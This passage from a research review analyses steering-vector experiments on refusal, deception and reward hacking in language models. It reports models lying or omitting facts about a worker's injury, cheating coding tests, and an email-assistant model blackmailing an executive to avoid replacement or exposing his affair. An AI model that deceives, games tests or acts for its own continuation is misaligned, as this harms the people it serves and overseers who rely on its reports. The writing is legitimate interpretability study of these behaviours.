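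This is strong evidence that one quantity can act as a bottleneck for refusing harmful requests, but the researchers had selected edges for their contribution to the refusal direction, so it isn't surprising that restoring the direction repaired most of the damage. A harder test would select edges for their effect on refusal itself, regardless of their contribution to that direction, and then restore the same component. If refusal returned, the evidence that one quantity controls it would be much stronger.

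Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to divide up a steering effect. In these models, a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, steered three such models with vectors built from single experts. On average, the best single-expert vectors recovered 78% of the effect of ordinary steering when the researchers could choose the location freely, but only 54% at the location that worked best for ordinary steering. Which experts the router favored for harmful prompts did not reliably predict which vectors would work.

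Marbut and colleagues conclude that refusal is spread unevenly through the model, with no single mechanism. The uneven spread is well supported, but it doesn't show that the parts are separate mechanisms. All the experts in a layer add their outputs to the same residual stream, where later layers could combine them into one score. The experiment also didn't identify any experts that favor compliance over refusal.

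### How self-repair can create a threshold

Later components sometimes compensate when an experimenter disturbs an earlier one, which complicates both ablations and dose-response curves. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more to the correct answer. Other late components, which normally reduce the score of the most likely token, reduced it less.

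*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a similar pair of routes in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the right name. When the main heads are missing, backup heads increase their support for the name, and negative heads, which normally lower its score, lower it less. Neither route involves a process that favors a different answer.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much of an ablated head's contribution the rest of the model replaces. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right token more strongly after losing a head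 that had supported it.

Normalization alone explains part of this, possibly about 30%. For example, if a layer rescales a residual stream of (4, 3) to length one, the first coordinate becomes 0.80. If that coordinate is halved beforehand, the stream is (2, 3), and the first coordinate becomes 0.55 after rescaling, not 0.40. Halving the input therefore reduces the output by less than a third, even without a component designed to act as a backup.

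Self-repair could also produce a threshold in a dose-response curve. Suppose the unsteered log-odds of refusal are 3, and each unit of dose subtracts 1. A backup component restores whatever steering removes, up to a limit of 3:

| Dose subtracted | Refusal without the backup | Refusal with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 50% | 95% |
| 6 | 5% | 50% |
| 9 | Under 1% | 5% |

With the backup, refusal stays at 95% up to a dose of 3 and then begins to fall. The flat stretch also appears in log-odds, so it isn't an artifact of yes-or-no labels. Both components in this model support refusal, so this pattern can occur without a compliance process growing strong enough to overcome refusal. An experimenter could test whether the backup causes the flat stretch by ablating the backup, after which refusal should start to fall at the smallest doses.

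That test has not yet been done for refusal. These self-repair studies removed layers or heads during ordinary text prediction, and the same components may respond differently to a vector added at graded strengths. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair varies too much between tokens to expect a single threshold for every prompt.

Compensation also makes it harder to interpret the part of a double dissociation in which an ablation leaves a behavior intact. The ablated features may play no part in the behavior, or other components may have compensated for their loss. Khindkar and Povarova's self-reference ablation left harmful-content refusal at 95%, which fits either explanation. Ablating both feature sets together would help, because it would also remove any backup among the harmful-content features. If harmful-content refusal then fell well below the 55% seen after ablating the harmful-content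 set alone, the self-reference features would be contributing to that refusal, even though the original experiment seemed to show that they didn't affect it.

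## Steering deception and honesty

Readers can usually recognize a refusal from the reply alone, but to recognize a deceptive answer they must know what facts the model had. Deception also takes several forms. In one of Luikham's scenarios for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the model compiles a factory's safety log. The system prompt states that a failed guard injured a worker and that reporting it will bring heavy fines. If a user asks whether a guard failure caused an injury, the model can deny it (fabrication) or leave the injury out of its answer (omission). In other experiments, deception is an action, such as recommending the investment that pays the adviser the most even though it is the worst option for the client.

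Strong steering can also damage a model's ability to use the facts in its prompt. Its false answers then look like lies, although nothing inside the model promoted deception. A deception score can therefore rise with steering strength either because the model has become more deceptive or because it has become less able to use those facts.

### Omission scores that fall and then rise

Luikham built steering vectors from instructed deception, where the system prompt told the model to deceive, and spontaneous deception, where the scenario only gave it a reason to. Each vector came from activations either at the last token of the prompt or over the response. Luikham added the vectors at layers 19 to 32, and a judge model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

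The vector from instructed omission at the last prompt token produced the kind of curve that a single control predicts. These are its effects on the spontaneous scenarios:

| Dose | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission score | 14.2 | 17.4 | 25.6 | 49.7 | 73.2 | 75.5 | 80.6 |
| Coherence | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 91 |

A vector from the responses to spontaneous scenarios behaved very differently when Luikham subtracted it:

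| Dose | Omission score | Coherence | Omission score under six random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.7 | 100 | – |
| −0.5 | 37.4 | 99 | 47.4 to 55.1 |
| −1 | 55.2 | 82 | 44.7 to 59.9 |
| −1.5 | 75.4 | 56 | 40.2 to 63.8 |

At −0.5 the score is lower than with any of the random directions, so the vector did reduce omission. At −1 its effect is indistinguishable from that of a random direction. At −1.5 the score is higher than with any of the random directions, which could suggest that steering the model away from omission triggered an opposing process.

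But the random directions don't control for broken text, because only this vector broke the model. Luikham also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. It was 4.8 without steering, at most 5.9 under random directions at −1.5, and 1,313 under this vector.

Luikham defined omission as failing to provide relevant true information, so a broken reply that leaves out the facts can score highly without concealing anything. The judge also became less reliable. Its agreement with a human rater, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from about 0.73 at moderate doses to 0.39 at doses of ±1.5. Coherence collapse best explains the rise from 37.4 to 75.4. A fairer control would be a random direction strong enough to raise perplexity by the same amount.

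Coherence scores miss some kinds of damage. Subtracting the corresponding fabrication vector at a dose of 1 raised the fabrication score from 6.2 to 20.4, well above the random range of 4.1 to 10.5. Coherence stayed at 99, but perplexity was 44, about nine times its normal level. The model may have been writing fluent but wrong sentences out of confusion rather than deception. An experimenter could test this by asking the steered model about the same facts in a prompt that gives it no reason to lie, where wrong answers would point to confusion.

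A milder reversal occurred with the vector from spontaneous omission at the last prompt token, which lowered the score to 14.0 at −1 but only to 23.3 at −1.5, where coherence was still 99. Random directions moved the score by as much as 14 points at −1.5, so the nine-point rebound is weak evidence of a real reversal.

### Directions that detect deception without controlling it

Luikham's best steering vectors came from the last prompt token, where vectors generally steered better and did less damage than those from response tokens. Yet deception was much harder to detect there: a classifier trained on response tokens told honest from deceptive spontaneous replies with 93% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while the figure at the last prompt token was 53%, barely above chance. Response activations partly reflect deceptive words the model has already written, which makes them easy to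 classify but not necessarily useful for changing what it writes. Averaging over many prompts can also recover a direction too faint to classify any single prompt.

In *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), classifiers trained on lies from one family of small models detected lies in two other families, with an average AUC of 0.93 (the probability that a classifier scores a random lie above a random honest answer). But steering failed completely when Nyoma added the average difference between lying and honest activations to Qwen2.5-1.5B as it answered eight factual questions that it normally got right.

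When Nyoma counted only plausible false answers as successes, the vector succeeded on none of the eight questions at any layer or strength. An earlier count had scored all eight as successes because none of the answers contained the correct word, but the model had replaced it with implausible words, such as "Harmony" for Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest. Subtracting the vector when the model was lying never restored the true answer either. With so few questions, even a true success rate of about 30% could still produce no successes.

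The odd answers suggest that the direction may represent fiction more than deception. Nyoma elicited the lies by telling the model to play a fiction game, and adding the direction made the model write as though it were inventing a story. But a direction from a bluffing game did no better, so the fiction game can't be the whole explanation.

Nyoma also describes an internal "conflict signature", which appears to be direct evidence of competing pathways. It is the share of variation in a run's activations left after removing the eight strongest components. It was about twice as high in a GPT-2 model trained to lie after a trigger word as in one trained only on the same wrong answers. Because the second model never learned the right answers, Nyoma attributes the difference to conflict between knowing the truth and stating a falsehood.

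A simpler explanation is that the trigger lengthens the prompt, and longer prompts tend to raise the measure. Nyoma tested prompt length in Qwen2.5-1.5B by padding the honest prompts. Lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, although the ratio fell from 1.49 to 1.33. But the padding repeated one word, which adds less variety than an instruction to play a game. Even a perfect measure of variety would not identify two processes that an experimenter could alter separately.

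Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared an internal readout with behavior in Llama-3.1-8B. For the readout, they steered the model while it processed a transcript of an honest assistant, then asked whether that assistant had been deceptive. A readout of 1 means that steering moved the model's answer as far as replacing the honest transcript with a deceptive one would. For behavior, they steered the model while it wrote its own reply, and a judge scored the reply for deception. These are the results for a difference-of-means vector on scenarios that gave the model's character an incentive to lie:

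| Dose | Internal readout | Judged deception (1–10) | Judged coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 7.96 | 2.96 |
| −1 | −0.02 | 6.46 | 5.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.71 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 7.12 | 6.83 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 6.71 | 4.12 |

At dose 2, the readout had moved by about a third of the full gap, while judged deception was the same as without steering. Judged deception was highest at dose −2, where the vector should have made the model more honest and the text was least coherent. With a second vector, from a logistic-regression classifier, judged deception rose from 5.58 to 7.88 between doses −2 and 1, while the readout fell from 0.22 to −0.02. Each score averages only 24 replies, and the researchers did not check the judge's scores against human ratings, so small differences are weak evidence.

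Bajwa and Poesio conclude that the readout measures the model's perception of deception, while the judge measures its behavior. A vector that changes whether a model calls someone else's words deceptive does not necessarily change whether the model itself deceives.

### Resistance or the wrong vector

A flat curve could mean that a second process cancels the effect of steering, as the backup component did in the self-repair example. It could also mean that the vector represents something that accompanies deception without causing it. If the score is yes-or-no, the log-odds may also have moved too little to change any answer.

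If a process protects the behavior itself, it should also resist other vectors aimed at that behavior. Luikham's results are evidence against such a process for omission, because vectors from the last prompt token strongly reduced omission in the same model and scenarios where the response vectors soon failed. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a post about one model in one blackmail scenario, reports the same contrast. Adding or subtracting a direction that could be decoded from the activations barely changed the blackmail rate. Ablating it brought the rate to zero, but only because the output became gibberish. Steering with a direction that contrasted "desperate" with "calm" lowered the rate from 67% to 13% or raised it to 80% while the text stayed coherent. The author is about 80% confident that this steering effect is real.

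The default explanation for the failures should be that the vector isn't causal, because this doesn't require assuming an additional process. A process could conceivably block one vector and let the other through. To make a case for such resistance, an experimenter would need to find the vector's effect in the layers just after the point of steering, show that a later component removes it, and then ablate that component and see the behavior change.

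### Reward hacking and lies in short stories

Reward hacking means scoring well on a test in a way its designers didn't intend. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating. The unsteered model cheated on 27% of them. Adding a vector optimized to promote honest submissions reduced this to 0%, while success on the original, solvable tasks rose from 75% to 82%.

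The researchers then asked whether a reward-hacking vector also affects lying. They built it from the difference between reasoning that led to a hack and reasoning that declined one, and added it while the model wrote short stories. In each story, someone asks the main character a question that is costly to answer honestly. The table gives the share of stories in which the character lied, with 90% confidence intervals in parentheses. Each figure comes from 20 stories:

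| Question in the story | Dose −16 | Dose 0 | Dose 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you lead the project on your résumé? | 90% (74–97) | 70% (52–84) | 80% (62–91) |
| Did the stereo break in transit? | 25% (13–43) | 45% (28–63) | 90% (74–97) |
| Did you see my scene in the play? | 10% (3–26) | 15% (6–32) | 35% (20–53) |
| What happened to the loaf of rye? | 10% (3–26) | 35% (20–53) | 70% (52–84) |
| Did you see who scraped the car? | 20% (9–38) | 15% (6–32) | 40% (24–58) |
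| Was my gift the expensive sweater? | 5% (1–20) | 20% (9–38) | 20% (9–38) |

Steering strongly affects lying in the stereo story but has almost no effect in the résumé story. Most of the other differences between stories are within noise. The researchers tested nine doses from −16 to 16. Lines fitted to the log-odds of lying in each story have slopes that differ somewhat more than chance would predict (p ≈ 0.03). Without the résumé story, the other five are consistent with one shared slope (p ≈ 0.8), which adds about 0.05 to the log-odds of lying per unit of dose.

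Five of the six stories fit the strict single-gain account, in which stories start at different points but share the same gain. The résumé story doesn't fit, and a ceiling can't explain its flat response, because its lie rate had plenty of room to fall under negative steering. But that story is a single prompt, and testing several rewordings of the same situation would show whether the flat response comes from the situation or the wording.

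The résumé story also distorts the average. Meek and colleagues report that steering away from hacking had a smaller effect than steering toward it. Over all six stories, the lie rate was 33% without steering, 27% at −16 and 56% at 16. Excluding the résumé story, the rates were 26%, 14% and 51%. Steering away from hacking then lowers the log-odds of lying by about 0.8 and steering toward it raises them by 1.1, so the two effects are nearly symmetrical.

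Fictional characters tell these lies, and a model can write a dishonest character without deceiving its user. The curves therefore measure a tendency in storytelling that may or may not carry over to the model's own answers.

### The sentence where deception becomes likely

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, located the point in four models' written reasoning at which each model became likely to deceive, which a label on the finished answer doesn't reveal. They built five settings that reward deception without asking for it: a bluffing card game, maze guidance, investment advice, used-car sales and a job negotiation. A program labeled most outcomes using the hidden facts, such as the cards a player held.

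The researchers cut a reasoning trace after a chosen sentence, generated 50 continuations from there, and counted how many ended in deception. They repeated this at other sentences to see how the chance of deception changed as the reasoning grew. They called a sentence a commitment point if adding it raised that chance by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a sentence would be a commitment point if 10 of 50 continuations were deceptive before it and 35 of 50 after it, a rise from 20% to 70%.

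Such jumps appeared in 58% of deceptive traces from R1-Distill Qwen-7B but only 16% of those from GPT-OSS-20B. In the other traces, the chance of deception rose in smaller steps or was already high. Commitment points came, on average, about 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

The odds of deception can jump without honesty and deception competing inside the model. Once a model has written that it will claim to hold three kings, a deceptive continuation is the one consistent with that sentence, so the sentence may act as input, like the Chinese text in Liu's experiment. Sampling shows where the odds change, but an intervention is needed to show what inside the model changes them.

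Merrill and Srivastava compared a deceptive sentence with an honest alternative that followed the same text. They looked for attention heads whose activations, when copied from the honest version into the deceptive one, made the deceptive sentence less likely. Between 8 and 128 heads, depending on the model, were enough. They chose the heads using only the card game, but copying the same heads' activations in the other four settings also lowered the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens, by 31% to 77%. Doing the same with random heads mostly lowered it by less than 15%.

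Making one sentence less likely doesn't necessarily prevent deception, because the model can deceive using different words. The researchers therefore also steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B as it wrote freely. They added the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads for the first 50 tokens after the cut. Deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%, averaged over ten starting points in each setting. The model could still turn to deception once the steering stopped, so longer steering might reduce it further.

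The heads seem to carry something common to several kinds of deception, which suggests that these kinds partly share a control mechanism. The experiment used only one steering strength, so it produced no dose-response curve. It also didn't test whether a different set of heads supports honesty. The maze labels are unreliable because any move off the shortest path counts as deceptive, even an honest mistake.

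### Blackmail, anger and a third outcome

A harmful behavior can become less common at high steering strengths because another harmful behavior has replaced it. The clearest example comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions along which activations also varied in emotionally neutral text. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the activations' typical length, which makes strengths easier to compare across layers.

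Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a blackmail test in which the model plays an email assistant. The assistant learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

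Anger had a different effect. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but at high strength the model revealed the affair to the whole company instead, which destroyed its leverage. A plot of blackmail alone would show a rise and then a fall, and the fall would look like the model becoming more restrained.

One quantity can produce this curve if it favors three outcomes unequally. In a made-up example, let the scores be 0 for restraint, −1.25 + α for blackmail and −7 + 3α for exposing the affair. The softmax turns them into these probabilities:

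| Dose α | Restraint | Blackmail | Exposing the affair | Either harmful act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 22% | Under 1% | 22% |
| 1 | 56% | 43% | 1% | 44% |
| 2 | 29% | 61% | 11% | 71% |
| 3 | 7% | 41% | 52% | 93% |
| 4 | 1% | 9% | 90% | 99% |

Exposure starts out very unlikely but gains three times as much per unit of dose as blackmail does, so it eventually overtakes blackmail. Restraint becomes less likely at every step. Blackmail therefore rises and then falls, as "Unfortunately" did in the earlier example when "Sorry" replaced it. Discarding incoherent outputs wouldn't remove this reversal, because an output that exposes the affair can be coherent. The remedy is to record every outcome separately and also plot the harmful ones together.

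The same problem can make steering toward honesty look more effective than it is. Luikham's test counted a fabricated answer as having become honest if its fabrication score fell below 50, so a reply that withheld the truth instead of fabricating could pass. This was more likely because the judge sometimes treated fabrication and omission as mutually exclusive.

The "desperate" and "calm" vectors have opposite effects, which could reflect two competing drives or two ends of one scale. When Sofroniew and colleagues checked which words each vector promotes, they found "desperate" among the words that the calm vector suppressed most. Adding the calm vector may therefore work partly by removing desperation.

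A single scale explains the effect of the "nervous" vector less easily. Reducing this vector increased blackmail, which Anthropic compares to removing hesitation. Nervousness and desperation are both tense, unpleasant states, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that similar emotions have similar vectors. If these two vectors overlap, reducing nervousness should also reduce desperation and make blackmail rarer. Blackmail became more common instead, so nervousness may inhibit it through a pathway partly separate from the one that promotes it. Researchers could test this by lowering nervousness while holding activity along the desperate direction fixed.

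Reward hacking provides stronger evidence that more than one quantity is involved. On coding tasks that the model could not complete honestly, steering away from calm and steering toward desperation increased cheating by similar amounts. Steering away from calm filled the text with capitalized outbursts and celebrations, but when steered toward desperation, the model sometimes cheated in composed, methodical prose. If one quantity controlled both cheating and emotional language, equal amounts of cheating should come with equally emotional text. However, Anthropic describes the difference in language through examples, and a proper state-trace test would need a score for how emotional the text is.

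### Are honesty and deception separate drives?

The emotion results suggest that several internal quantities affect whether a model blackmails or cheats. They don't establish that a drive toward honesty competes with a drive toward deception, because a model can blackmail someone using only true statements, or cheat and openly say so. If honesty were a separate drive, an experimenter should be able to weaken it without strengthening the pull toward deception, and honest answers should then become rarer.

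Luikham's vectors offer some support for separate routes. At the last prompt token, the directions for instructed and spontaneous omission were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.008 at layer 35, yet vectors of both kinds cut omission from 49.7 to below 18 at a dose of −1. These directions may reflect different mechanisms, or they may feed the same later components, as Cheng and colleagues found for refusal vectors. Luikham also measured the similarity a few layers above the steered layers, so it could be different at the layers that were steered. Both vectors change deception itself, so neither isolates a process that produces honesty.

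Meek and colleagues have the most promising materials for a direct test. They computed one direction for reasoning that leads to a hack and another for reasoning that declines to hack, each relative to the rest of the model's reasoning. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, so they partly point the same way, whereas opposite ends of one scale should point in opposite ways. The researchers suggest that the shared part reflects being close to a decision, since a model tends to hack or decline just before it acts.

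But they steered only along the difference between the two directions, which moves the model away from hacking and toward declining at once. This difference also pushes the model toward finishing its turn, so some of the drop in hacking could come from giving up sooner. It would be more informative to steer the two directions separately, after removing the tendency to finish. The experimenter could choose a strength for each that lowers hacking by the same amount, then compare how often the model submits an honest failure and how often it keeps working. If the choice depends on a single quantity, those rates should match too. If they differ, hacking and declining depend on more than one quantity, and the experimenter could then test whether weakening the declining direction increases hacking while activity along the hacking direction stays fixed.
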